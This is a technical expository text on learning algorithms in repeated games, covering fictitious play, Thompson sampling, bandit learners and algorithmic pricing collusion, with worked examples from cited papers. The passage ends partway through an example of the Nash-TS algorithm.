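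### Fictitious play

The classic model of learning in repeated games is fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951. Each player best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions. Under fictitious play in matching pennies, player 1 always shows heads when S is positive, whereas a Thompson sampling agent shows heads with probability Φ(S/√n). Ortega and Braun describe their agents as a generalisation of fictitious play that responds to random beliefs about the opponent instead of observed frequencies. Players using either method assume that the opponent's strategy is fixed, which *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) describes as an error. In that paper, fictitious play converges if the players' beliefs converge to an equilibrium. By that standard, the two samplers in matching pennies also converge.

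Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies in fictitious play approach the set of Nash equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game. Her proof also implies a bound on the duality gap of the players' average play, which is the sum of what both players could gain by switching to a best response. If the players have m and n actions, the gap after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks much faster, at rate t^(−1/2), whatever the number of actions.

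The first counterexample, from 2014, relied on an adversary to choose among tied best responses. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) removed the need for an adversary with a ten-action game in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first round. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then proved that no single exponent works for every game. For each whole number k ≥ 2, it constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). At k = 8, each player has 76 actions, and halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds.

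The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors, where players repeat each action in longer and longer runs. In phase q, the three runs last 3q + 5, 3q + 6 and 3q + 7 rounds, and the highest cumulative payoff rises by one. After q phases, the time t is of order q² and this payoff is of order q. The gap is proportional to the payoff divided by t, so it is of order t^(−1/2). Adding actions makes the players repeat long stretches of the smaller game, so the gap shrinks even more slowly.

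Approaching the set of equilibria also does not mean settling on one of them. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives a game with these payoffs to player 1:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Player 1 plays an equilibrium strategy as long as it chooses top between 25% and 75% of the time. While its past frequency of top is inside this range, player 2's best response is right, which gives player 1 the same payoff from top and bottom. Player 1 therefore has no reason to change rows and repeats the same one until the frequency leaves the range. Player 2 then switches to the column that gives that row a payoff of zero, player 1 eventually changes rows, and the frequency drifts back across the range. Moon proved that in games of this kind, if player 1 starts without a history, its frequencies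 never settle at a single point, whatever rule is used to break ties.

Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play may not approach equilibrium at all, as Shapley showed in 1963 with an example in which it cycles.

### Adding noise to past payoffs

Fictitious play is easy to exploit because it is predictable. Suppose player 1 uses it in matching pennies against an opponent who alternates between heads and tails. After each head, player 1 predicts heads, but the opponent plays tails. In the other rounds the counts are tied, so player 1 guesses. Over 100 rounds it makes 75 errors on average, compared with 53.5 for the sampler. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes fictitious play as "all-or-nothing", because it ignores an action only slightly worse than the best one.

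One remedy is follow the perturbed leader, an algorithm that adds random noise to each action's total past payoff and plays the action with the highest result. In matching pennies, heads would have earned player 1 a total of S and tails −S. Thompson sampling is approximately the same algorithm here, because the sampled θ is above one half roughly when S + √n Z is positive, where Z is standard normal. The noise in the totals therefore grows as √n. Lewi and colleagues credit earlier work with showing that the two methods are equivalent when the prior is Gaussian.

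Smooth fictitious play achieves a similar effect by choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(ηu), where u is the action's average payoff against the opponent's past play. A larger η makes the choice less random. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* recommends an η of about √n after n rounds. When S = √n, this gives heads a probability of 0.88, close to the sampler's 0.84.

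The randomness must fade, but not too fast. If η stays constant, smooth fictitious play can keep its average regret against the best fixed action below a chosen positive level, but the regret need not vanish. According to *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013), it does vanish if η grows as a power of n smaller than 1. *Consistency of vanishing smooth fictitious play* (2011) uses matching pennies to show that η = n grows too fast. Against coins that alternate between heads and tails, a player with η = n would show heads with probability 0.88 after every head, however long the game lasts, and would be wrong in 69% of rounds instead of 50%. The Thompson sampler's randomness corresponds to η of order √n, which is well within the range where regret vanishes. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) adopts smooth fictitious play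 for agents that negotiate repeatedly, and gives the same reason for the noise, that it keeps opponents from exploiting the agent.

Thompson sampling can also work without assuming a fixed opponent. In *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning* (Terenin and Negrea, 2025), each hypothesis is a complete list of the payoffs that an adversary will assign in the remaining rounds. The agent samples one such list, adds each action's sampled payoffs to its actual past total, and plays the action with the highest sum. It must know the number of rounds, T, and see after each round what every action would have earned. With a Gaussian prior, this is again follow the perturbed leader, but here the noise shrinks as fewer payoffs remain to be drawn.

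Terenin and Negrea measure regret against the best fixed action in hindsight and split it into two parts. The first is the regret the agent would expect if its prior were correct, and the second is the excess because the real adversary behaves differently. For N actions, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a prior with standard deviation σ, they bound the first part by σ√(2T log N) and the second by (2/σ)√(2T log N). The sum of these bounds is smallest at σ = √2, where it equals 4√(T log N). They state a total of 2√(T log N), which does not follow from the two bounds, but both totals grow at the best possible rate, √(T log N). They started from an earlier result for three actions with discounted payoffs, in which the learner's exact equilibrium strategy against an adversary is a form of Thompson sampling whose prior is the adversary's optimal strategy.

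These guarantees depend on the agent knowing what its other actions would have earned. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* that when the agent also has to estimate the payoffs, plain Thompson sampling combined with a standard no-regret rule can have regret that grows in proportion to time.

### Thompson's response in poker

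Poker programs know the payoffs, but they face a harder version of the same problem because they often do not see the opponent's cards. In *Bayes' Bluff*, which dates from 2005, Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) assume that the opponent has a fixed strategy, although they call this unrealistic. Their program draws 1,000 candidate strategies from its prior before a match and updates the probability of each one after every hand. If a player folds, the program does not see the opponent's cards, so it adds up the probabilities of all the cards the opponent could have held.

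They compare three ways of using the resulting posterior:

- **Bayesian best response** maximises the average payoff over all the candidates.
- **Maximum a posteriori response** is the best response to the most probable candidate.
- **Thompson's response** is Thompson sampling with one draw per hand.

Southey and colleagues suggest that Thompson's response may be more robust than always responding to the most probable candidate, which might never reveal some parts of the opponent's strategy.

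Southey and colleagues tested all three methods in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting, in matches of 200 hands. The methods had similar results against opponents drawn from the prior and against an equilibrium strategy. In the equilibrium matches, one candidate dominated the posterior in fewer than 20 hands, so all three methods were responding to almost the same strategy. But Bayesian best response did substantially worse than the other two against a program that was itself learning. They suggest that this method's posterior stayed spread over several candidates that called for conflicting play, but they draw no firm conclusion because a learning opponent violates their assumptions.

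A fixed list of candidates can also mislead the program about an opponent who never changes. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays each action a third of the time, and the program has three candidates:

| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
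| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The true strategy is exactly the average of the three candidates, but the posterior concentrates on A. Candidate A fits the data slightly better than C and much better than B, so its weight approaches one. After 300 rounds with equal numbers of each action, its weight is above 0.998. The best response to A is scissors, so a program using Thompson's response eventually plays scissors almost every time. This doesn't lower its expected payoff against the original opponent, but an opponent that learned could win nearly every round by playing rock.

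Ganzfried then compared the methods in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. Each method played 3,000 hands against each of 100 opponents drawn from the prior, and the sampling methods used ten candidate strategies per opponent. A new method searches all possible strategies for the most probable one instead of choosing from a list.

| Method | Average payoff per hand at the end |
|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 0.576 |
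| Ganzfried's new method | 0.573 |
| Bayesian best response | 0.557 |
| Thompson's response | 0.547 |
| Maximum a posteriori response | 0.537 |
| Best-performing equilibrium strategy | 0.173 |

Most of the benefit came from modelling the opponent at all, since even the weakest of these methods earned three times as much as the equilibrium strategy. Ganzfried proved that the new method's estimate converges to the opponent's true strategy if the program keeps making observations that distinguish that strategy from every alternative. Playing best responses to the current estimate does not guarantee such observations. For example, a player who always folds in some situation never sees the cards the opponent would have shown.

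## Agents that do not know they are playing against each other

The agents in the previous section knew the payoffs and saw at least some of what their opponents did. In the "blindfolded game" of Chen and colleagues, two players repeatedly choose between two actions, and each sees only its own actions and payoffs. Chen and colleagues have in mind competing firms, which know their own sales but usually not their rivals'.

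Regulators worry that pricing algorithms in this position could learn to keep prices high without any agreement, which is known as algorithmic collusion. Some economists use the word "collusion" only for firms that punish a rival for cutting its price. Here, as in much research on learning algorithms, it means any lasting outcome in which sellers charge more than the Nash equilibrium price. Chen and colleagues' theorem on Thompson sampling covers only games in which the players have nothing to gain from colluding, although their paper's title includes the phrase "no algorithmic collusion".

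### Two samplers and eight numbers

The prior and the noise are the same as in the earlier example, where a matching-pennies player estimates only the value of heads. After an agent plays an action N times and earns a total payoff of s from it, the posterior for that action is normal with mean s/(N + 1) and variance 1/(N + 1).

Let x₁ and x₂ be player 1's posterior means for its two actions, and w₁ and w₂ the variances. The difference between its draws for the two actions is normal with mean x₁ − x₂ and variance w₁ + w₂, so player 1 chooses action 1 with probability

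Φ((x₁ − x₂) / √(w₁ + w₂))

Suppose player 1 has taken action 1 three times for a total payoff of 1.2, and action 2 once for a payoff of 0.9. Then x₁ = 0.3, w₁ = 0.25, x₂ = 0.45 and w₂ = 0.5, and player 1 chooses action 1 with probability 0.43.

Player 2 has four corresponding quantities, y₁, y₂, v₁ and v₂. The eight numbers form the state of the game. They determine both players' choice probabilities, so nothing else about the past affects what happens next.

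Write Aᵢⱼ for player 1's expected payoff when player 1 takes action i and player 2 takes action j, and Bᵢⱼ for player 2's. Label the actions so that the equilibrium is for both players to take action 1. Chen and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, the state converges with probability one to

(A₁₁, A₂₁, B₁₁, B₁₂, 0, 0, 0, 0)

In this limit, each player has learned what its actions earn against an opponent who always takes action 1. Because x₁ stays above x₂ while the variances go to zero, the probability of taking action 1 goes to one. This is last-iterate convergence, which the two samplers in matching pennies did not achieve.

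### Following each run separately

Each time a player takes an action, its estimate of that action's payoff moves part of the way towards the latest payoff, in steps that get smaller as the player repeats the action. In the standard theory of stochastic approximation, the noise in such estimates averages out and they come to follow a differential equation, which shows where they can settle.

Chen and colleagues could not use this theory because a Thompson sampling agent updates its two estimates at very different rates. It takes the inferior action on the order of log n times in the first n rounds. One version of the theory covers estimates that update in different rounds, but only if they all update about equally often. Another covers cases where some estimates move much more slowly than others, but only if every estimate moves in every round.

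A third approach, which John Tsitsiklis used for another learning algorithm in 1994, considers each possible run of the process separately. It requires that a small change in the estimates have only a limited effect on the players' expected earnings. With Thompson sampling, that effect can be very large when the two estimates are close. If player 1 has taken each action 10,000 times and x₁ equals x₂, it chooses action 1 half the time. Raising x₁ by only 0.01 increases this to 76%. This change becomes steeper without limit as the player gathers more data.

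The proof therefore begins by showing that every run, apart from a set with total probability zero, eventually leaves the region where x₁ and x₂ are close. Chen and colleagues split the distance between each estimate and its limit into three parts:

- the effect of the starting value, which disappears;
- the averaged noise, which also disappears;
- the effect of rounds in which the other player took action 2, which for action i is never larger than |Aᵢ₂ − Aᵢ₁|.

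Under their second assumption, the last part is too small to close the gap between x₁ and x₂. The gap becomes permanent at a time that varies from run to run. After that, the choice probabilities respond less and less to changes in the estimates, and each update brings the expected payoffs closer to their limits. Convergence then follows from Tsitsiklis's argument.

The proof also requires that both players take each action infinitely often. Suppose a player took action 1 only finitely often. The variance of its posterior for that action would stop shrinking, so the chance of a high draw would stay above some positive number. Over infinitely many rounds, the player would take the action infinitely often, which is a contradiction. This argument works for any payoffs.

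### Where the theorem applies

Assumption 1 requires that a player's two actions never give that player the same payoff against the same action by the other player, and that the game has exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium. The second condition excludes matching pennies, which has no such equilibrium, and the game in which two drivers must choose the same side of the road, which has two.

Assumption 2 is much more restrictive. Chen and colleagues call it "somewhat artificial", and their abstract describes the condition on the payoffs as mild. It requires

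|A₁₂ − A₁₁| + |A₂₂ − A₂₁| < A₁₁ − A₂₁

and the corresponding inequality for player 2. In words, player 1's own choice must matter more than the combined effect of player 2's choice on its two payoffs.

No prisoner's dilemma satisfies this condition, although the paper does not say so. If action 1 is defection and action 2 is cooperation, the usual payoffs are A₁₁ = 1, A₁₂ = 5, A₂₁ = 0 and A₂₂ = 3. The left side is then 4 + 3 = 7 and the right side is 1. The condition also fails for other payoffs, because A₂₂ is larger than A₁₁ in every prisoner's dilemma, so |A₂₂ − A₂₁| alone exceeds the right side.

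| Game | A₁₁ | A₁₂ | A₂₁ | A₂₂ | Left side | Right side | Assumption 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game simulated by Chen and colleagues (player 1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | holds |
| Prisoner's dilemma simulated by Chen and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | fails |
| Prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 1 | fails |

The same reasoning excludes every game in which both players would prefer some other outcome to the equilibrium. A player who switches to action 2 alone earns less, because the equilibrium is a best response. Both players could therefore do better only if they both switched, which would require A₂₂ > A₁₁. The theorem thus rules out collusion only in games that have no collusive outcome, so it is no evidence that Thompson sampling avoids collusion when both players would gain from it.

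Assumption 2 also makes the convergence less surprising, because it implies that action 1's lowest expected payoff is higher than action 2's highest. In the first game in the table, action 1 earns player 1 between 0.4 and 0.5, and action 2 earns it between 0.2 and 0.3. Whatever player 2 does, player 1's average payoffs from the two actions eventually fall within these ranges, so ignoring player 2 does not stop it from learning to prefer action 1.

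Chen and colleagues leave open whether convergence holds without Assumption 2. To test this, they simulated the prisoner's dilemma in the second row, where defection earns 0.1 more than cooperation whatever the other player does. They did one run of 300,000 rounds with the standard priors and another with priors that favoured cooperation. In both runs, the players' probability of defecting approached one.

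### How defection can look worse than it is

In any single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection earns more than cooperation. But an agent that does not know it has an opponent compares its average payoff from the rounds in which it cooperated with its average from the rounds in which it defected, and the other agent may have behaved differently in the two sets of rounds. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024), first presented as *Naive Algorithmic Collusion*, analyses this comparison for several bandit algorithms.

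Let c be the share of a player's cooperative rounds in which the other also cooperated, and d the share of its defecting rounds in which the other also defected. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation has averaged 3c and defection 5 − 4d. Cooperation therefore looks better when

3c + 4d > 5

If the two players' choices are unrelated and the other player cooperates with probability q, then c = q and d = 1 − q. The left side is then 4 − q, which is never above 5. Douglas and colleagues proved more generally that, whatever the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can look better than defection only if the players' past choices are positively correlated.

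Two Thompson sampling agents draw independently in each round, but their choices can still be correlated over time, because what each has learned depends on what the other did. Suppose that after 20 rounds the players have this history, which is the same from either player's point of view:

| The player's action | Other cooperated | Other defected | Average payoff | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
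| Cooperate | 9 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.45 |
| Defect | 1 | 9 | 1.4 | 1.27 |

If we ignore the noise in the payoffs, each player now cooperates with probability 0.997. If both keep cooperating, the average for cooperation rises to 3 and its variance shrinks, until each player defects only about once in 200 million rounds. Each defection against a cooperating player would earn 5, and about ten of them would make defection look better again. Because a sampler never permanently stops trying either action, these defections would eventually happen, but far too late to matter in practice.

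Such a history is unlikely to arise by chance. Two players tossing fair coins would match in at least 18 of 20 rounds about once in 5,000 attempts. Learning can make matches more common, though nobody seems to have worked out how often this happens with Thompson sampling.

The simulation by Chen and colleagues was unlikely to reveal this problem, because its payoffs are small compared with the noise. With their payoffs of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the same 20-round history would make each player cooperate with probability 0.62 instead of 0.997. Both players would keep trying both actions, and the accidental correlation would soon fade. Two runs of this game are therefore weak evidence about prisoner's dilemmas in which the payoff differences are larger than the noise.

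### Bandit learners in the prisoner's dilemma

Douglas and colleagues did not test Thompson sampling, because it needs a prior and they wanted agents that start with no model. But their results for other algorithms show that the outcome depends strongly on how an agent explores.

The clearest case of collusion involves upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms. A UCB agent adds a bonus to the average payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks each time the agent takes the action, so the agent eventually retries actions it has neglected. The rule is deterministic, except perhaps in breaking ties, so two identical UCB agents with the same history make the same choice. The only outcomes they experience are mutual cooperation, worth 3, and mutual defection, worth 1, so both estimate a higher payoff for cooperation.

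Douglas and colleagues proved that two copies of any deterministic bandit algorithm of this general kind will learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. For UCB, the result still holds with random tie-breaking if the exploration bonus is large enough. The same agents would also reach the equilibrium in a symmetric game that satisfies Assumption 2, because they would compare A₁₁ with A₂₂, and A₁₁ is larger. In that game, an algorithm that always colludes in the prisoner's dilemma would therefore behave as Chen and colleagues' theorem predicts for Thompson sampling.

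Collusion doesn't require exact symmetry between the players. In 73,000 simulated games of 10,000 rounds, with random payoffs and different exploration bonuses for the two players, 41.3% ended in collusion. When one player started up to 99 rounds before the other, 37.7% of 71,000 games ended in collusion. Small changes in the payoffs or bonuses could change the outcome, with no clear pattern.

An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, but with probability ε it picks one at random. Douglas and colleagues proved that two such agents always learn to defect if ε stays constant. Even when both favor cooperation, each still defects at random, usually while the other cooperates, and so learns that defection earns a higher reward. The drawback of a constant ε is that the agent never stops choosing at random, so in a fixed environment its regret against the best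 action grows in proportion to time.

Agents can avoid this loss by reducing ε over time, but then they sometimes collude. At first, both choose almost at random, and defection earns more. As both turn to defection, its average payoff falls towards the payoff for mutual defection. The average for cooperation changes less, because they rarely try it. If cooperation's average ends up higher, both may return to it after they have almost stopped exploring. Suppose the payoffs are shifted so that cooperating alone earns 0. When ε falls slowly, collusion is then likely if mutual defection earns less than about a quarter of what mutual cooperation earns. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection earns a third as much as mutual cooperation, so these agents would more often learn to defect.

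The effect of more exploration varies. When agents choose completely at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to the better action, the probability of collusion falls exponentially with the length of the exploration phase, because their random choices are independent.

Chen and colleagues think the agents in their setting do not collude mainly because they lack information about the other player. The results for UCB count against this explanation, since UCB agents lack that information too. Chen and colleagues also suggest that Thompson sampling may explore enough to avoid collusion, which fits these results better. But a Thompson sampling agent explores less as it learns, as does an ε-greedy agent with falling ε, and Douglas and colleagues classify both as algorithms that may or may not collude.

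### Thompson sampling in price competition

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, tested Thompson sampling in games where sellers could gain from collusion. In these games, known as Bertrand competition, sellers set prices and customers respond. In one example, a seller with price a, facing a rival with price b, sells 0.48 − 0.9a + 0.6b units at no cost. The equilibrium price is 0.40, but joint profits are highest when both charge 0.80. If the sellers had only these two prices to choose from, their profits would form a prisoner's dilemma:

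| | Rival charges 0.80 | Rival charges 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 0.80** | 0.192 | 0 |
| **Seller charges 0.40** | 0.240 | 0.144 |

Bichler and colleagues simulated five two-seller markets with different demand and costs. Each seller chose among about 20 prices and saw only its own profit. The researchers ran every pairing of algorithms ten times in each market, for 250,000 rounds per run. They measured final prices on a scale where 0 is the equilibrium price and 1 is the price that maximises joint profits.

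| Algorithms | Average price index |
|---|---|
| UCB against itself | 0.78 |
| UCB against ε-greedy | 0.23 |
| ε-greedy against itself | 0.05 |
| Exp3 against itself | 0.05 |
| UCB against Thompson sampling | 0.03 |
| Thompson sampling against itself | 0.00 |

Thompson sampling consistently reached equilibrium prices in fewer than 50,000 rounds in the market described above. Its index had a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs, sellers and markets, compared with 0.33 for UCB. It also stayed near equilibrium with up to ten sellers. UCB prices fell as the number of sellers grew, but were still above equilibrium with ten.

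This is much better evidence than the two runs of the prisoner's dilemma, because it covers 50 runs in markets where collusion would have been profitable. It is not a proof, though, and the result may depend on the scale of the profits. The profits in the table above are all well below 1, so a sampler that assumes noise of variance 1 would keep experimenting for a long time. Bichler and colleagues report that reasonable changes to the algorithms' parameters did not alter their results.

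They did prove convergence for another class of algorithms, which they call mean-based. Such an algorithm almost never takes an action that would have earned clearly less than another action on average over all past rounds, including those in which the agent did something else. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection would have earned more than cooperation in every round, so it always has the higher average, no matter how the players' choices were correlated.

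A Thompson sampling agent averages an action's payoffs only over the rounds in which it took that action. In the 20-round history above, the other player cooperated ten times, so always defecting would have earned an average of 3 per round and always cooperating 1.5. If this pattern continued, a mean-based algorithm would eventually have to give cooperation a negligible probability. Thompson sampling gives it a probability of 0.997 after these 20 rounds, and an even higher one after longer histories with the same proportions, so Thompson sampling with these normal posteriors is not mean-based.

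Exp3, the best-known mean-based algorithm for bandit feedback, corrects for the rounds in which an action was not taken. It divides the feedback from an action by the probability of taking it, so each trial of a rarely taken action counts for more. The resulting estimates over all rounds are correct on average but very noisy. The versions of Exp3 that Bichler and colleagues know to be mean-based learn too slowly to be practical. The version in the table explores at a constant rate and is not mean-based.

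The convergence proof eliminates bad actions in rounds. If one action is worse than another whatever the opponents do, a mean-based agent will almost stop using it. Once such actions are rare in the history, other actions may become clearly worse against the ones that remain, and the agents abandon those too. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defection survives. In symmetric Bertrand competition with the linear demand described above, at most two neighbouring prices survive, both next to the equilibrium. When the cheapest seller gets all the customers, only the lowest available price survives. The journal version of *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* extends the theorem to noisy payoffs and to sellers who enter the market at different times.

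Noise can also disrupt collusion between UCB sellers by giving them different histories. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, found that UCB sellers charged high prices when the noise was small enough for the sellers' price experiments to stay correlated. In a market with 100 prices, Douglas and colleagues found that UCB sellers learned to charge the maximum price when there was no noise and generally charged less when there was.

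### Deviations that nobody tries

Most reports of algorithmic collusion concern Q-learning. A Q-learning agent estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, counting the immediate reward and the value of the situation that follows. These agents often explore with an ε-greedy rule. In one of Bichler and colleagues' markets, two Q-learning sellers reached a price index of 0.95. Unlike the bandit algorithms, they observed both sellers' previous prices and trained for 3 million rounds.

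An agent that sees past prices could learn to punish a rival for undercutting it. Calvano and co-authors concluded in 2020 that Q-learning sellers do this, because when one seller cut its price in their simulations, prices fell and then recovered. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the pattern and tested the trained sellers with learning switched off. They found that prices stayed high, but the tests did not support punishment as the explanation. They conclude that "deviation is never tried", even though it would be profitable.

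This resembles the long period of cooperation in the 20-round example, where each player would have gained from defecting but almost never did. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) describe a similar mechanism, which they call spontaneous coupling, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. Collusion looks attractive when algorithms are slow to learn the value of the competitive action. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can, with positive probability, settle on high prices and keep them forever. Regulators who look only for punishment could miss such cases.

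High prices can also result from a wrong model of demand. Suppose each seller tries random prices for a while, then estimates how its sales depend on its own price, ignoring its rival's. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) identifies conditions under which such sellers end up charging more than the equilibrium price without threats. The outcome depends on how the sellers learn. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), Lin and Sarıtaç found a condition in 2025 under which two sellers with a similar model reach equilibrium.

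Firms can also choose how much their algorithms explore. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), two players each choose a constant exploration rate for an ε-greedy Q-learning algorithm, which then plays on their behalf. In every pure-strategy equilibrium of this choice, both players earn more than in the equilibrium of the underlying one-round game. The paper therefore recommends that competition policy regulate the choice of exploration rates. Thompson sampling has no exploration rate, but its users choose the prior and the assumed noise, which similarly affect how long it keeps experimenting.

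## Zero-sum games in which the payoffs must be learned

The bandit learners in the previous section saw only their own payoffs. A player who also sees the other player's actions can learn the whole payoff matrix. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this player can use Thompson sampling by drawing a matrix from its posterior, computing an equilibrium of that matrix and playing its own strategy from that equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The value of matching pennies is 0. However, the sampled strategy has this guarantee only for the sampled matrix, which may differ from the true one.

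### An opponent who withholds information

*Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) presents a game in which this method never stops losing. The table shows the learner's payoffs.

| | Opponent: left | Opponent: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner: top** | r | 0 |
| **Learner: bottom** | 0 | −1 |

The learner knows every payoff except r, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If r is 1, top is better for the learner and right is better for the opponent, whatever the other player does, so the equilibrium is top and right, with a value of 0. If r is −1, each player plays each action with probability 1/2 in equilibrium, and the value is −1/2.

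Suppose r is 1 and the opponent, who knows this, always plays right. The learner can observe r only when it plays top and the opponent plays left, so it never finds out what r is. In every round it has a 1/2 chance of drawing r = −1, in which case it plays bottom with probability 1/2. It therefore loses 1 point in a quarter of rounds on average, whereas always playing top would have earned it 0. Its expected loss is 250 after 1,000 rounds, and its regret against the value of the game grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

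The learner's mistake is to play bottom against right, and it learns nothing new about the payoffs from this because it already knows what that pair of actions pays. A doctor who prescribes the worse drug, by contrast, learns something about that drug. The opponent also loses nothing by hiding r, because right is its best action.

The opponent's behaviour does give evidence about r. If r were −1, an opponent playing its equilibrium strategy would choose left half the time, so the probability of it playing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. The learner cannot use this evidence because its hypotheses are about payoffs and do not include what the opponent knows.

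### Optimism that does not depend on chance

O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute the failure to the randomness of the draw. A Thompson sampling agent is optimistic about r in some rounds and pessimistic in others, and the opponent profits from the pessimistic ones. A UCB agent is optimistic in every round. In a matrix game, it adds its exploration bonus to every cell instead of every action and plays an equilibrium strategy of the resulting matrix. With m × n payoffs and T rounds, the bonus after N observations of a payoff is

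√(2 log(2T²mn) / N)

In the game above, with only r unknown, an optimistic learner assumes that r is 1 and plays top. This is correct if r is 1. If r is −1, the opponent can exploit the mistake only by playing left, which reveals r. If the opponent plays right, the learner earns 0, more than the game's value of −1/2.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. With high probability, the optimistic matrix is at least as large as the true one in every cell, so its value is at least as high. The learner's strategy would guarantee that higher value if the optimistic matrix were correct. Its expected shortfall in a round is therefore at most the average bonus of the cell that the players reach. Each visit to a cell reduces its bonus, and adding up the bonuses gives a regret of at most

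1 + 2√(mnT log(2mnT²))

for payoffs between 0 and 1. If we rescale the game above to this range, Thompson sampling loses 1/8 per round, or 125,000 after a million rounds, while the UCB bound is about 21,800.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also adapted K-learning, a Bayesian algorithm that evaluates uncertain payoffs with an exponential utility function, which gives extra weight to good outcomes. K-learning always plays top in the game above. Its regret, averaged over the prior, is at most 2√(mnT log k (1 + log T)), where k is the learner's number of actions. The paper presents both this bound and the UCB bound as covering informed opponents, but the proof for K-learning assumes that the opponent's strategy depends only on the history that both players have seen. This assumption excludes an opponent who knows r. The UCB bound has no such restriction because it holds for each fixed matrix.

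O'Donoghue and colleagues found the same difference when they simulated randomly generated games in which the learner had ten actions and the opponent five. They ran each method for 1,000 rounds in 100 trials. One opponent switched to a new random strategy every 50 rounds. Another knew the payoffs and the learner's current strategy and always played a best response.

| Method | Mean reward, switching opponent | Mean reward, best-responding opponent |
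|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling over matrices | 0.787 | 0.027 |
| UCB over matrices | 0.995 | 0.299 |
| K-learning | 0.935 | 0.421 |
| Exp3 | 1.092 | 0.180 |
| Thompson sampling over its own payoffs | 1.159 | −1.703 |

The agent in the last row ignores its opponent. It earned more than the other four methods against the switching opponent but lost heavily against the best responder. Learning the matrix removed most of that loss, but Thompson sampling still did much worse than the optimistic methods.

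O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*, define optimism more precisely. They call a strategy optimistic if an upper estimate of what it could earn is at least the expected value of the game. In the game above, the expected value is −1/4, the average of 0 and −1/2. The upper estimate for mixing top and bottom equally is −1/2, so Thompson sampling plays a strategy that is not optimistic whenever it draws r = −1. Their algorithm plays the strategy with the highest upper estimate, which in this game is always top. Its prior-averaged regret is of order √(mnT), up to logarithmic factors, again assuming that opponents know only the shared history. Optimism is sufficient for this bound but not necessary, so playing a strategy that is not optimistic does not by itself prove that regret is linear.

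### The duality gap as a measure

Regret against the value of the game can be low even when the players are far from equilibrium. Suppose player 1 shows heads 90% of the time in matching pennies and player 2 shows heads 50% of the time. Both players earn 0 on average, which is the value of the game, so neither has any regret by this measure. But player 2 could earn 0.8 per round on average by always showing tails.

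The duality gap, the measure in the results on fictitious play, captures this. If player 1 uses strategy x, player 2 uses y, and A contains player 1's payoffs, the gap is

Gap(x, y) = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ

The first term is the most player 1 could earn against y, and the second is the least player 1 could earn with x. In the example, the gap is 0 − (−0.8) = 0.8. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

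Abe and colleagues sum the gap over all T rounds. If this cumulative gap grows more slowly than T, the average gap goes to zero, and so does the gap of the players' average strategies, which can never exceed the average gap. The cumulative gap is a demanding measure because it is at least as large as the sum of both players' regrets against their best fixed actions.

### One learner choosing for both players

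Abe and colleagues asked whether Thompson sampling can find an equilibrium when a single learner controls both sides. Their algorithm, Nash-TS, first plays every pair of actions once. In each later round it does the following:

1. For each cell of the matrix, it draws a payoff from a normal distribution whose mean is the average payoff observed in that cell and whose variance is σ²/N, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and N is the number of observations.
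2. It computes a Nash equilibrium (x, y) of the sampled matrix.
3. It draws player 1's action from x and player 2's action from y, independently of each other.
4. It observes one noisy payoff and updates only that cell.

Suppose the learner draws this matrix in matching pennies:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1.1 | 0.8 |

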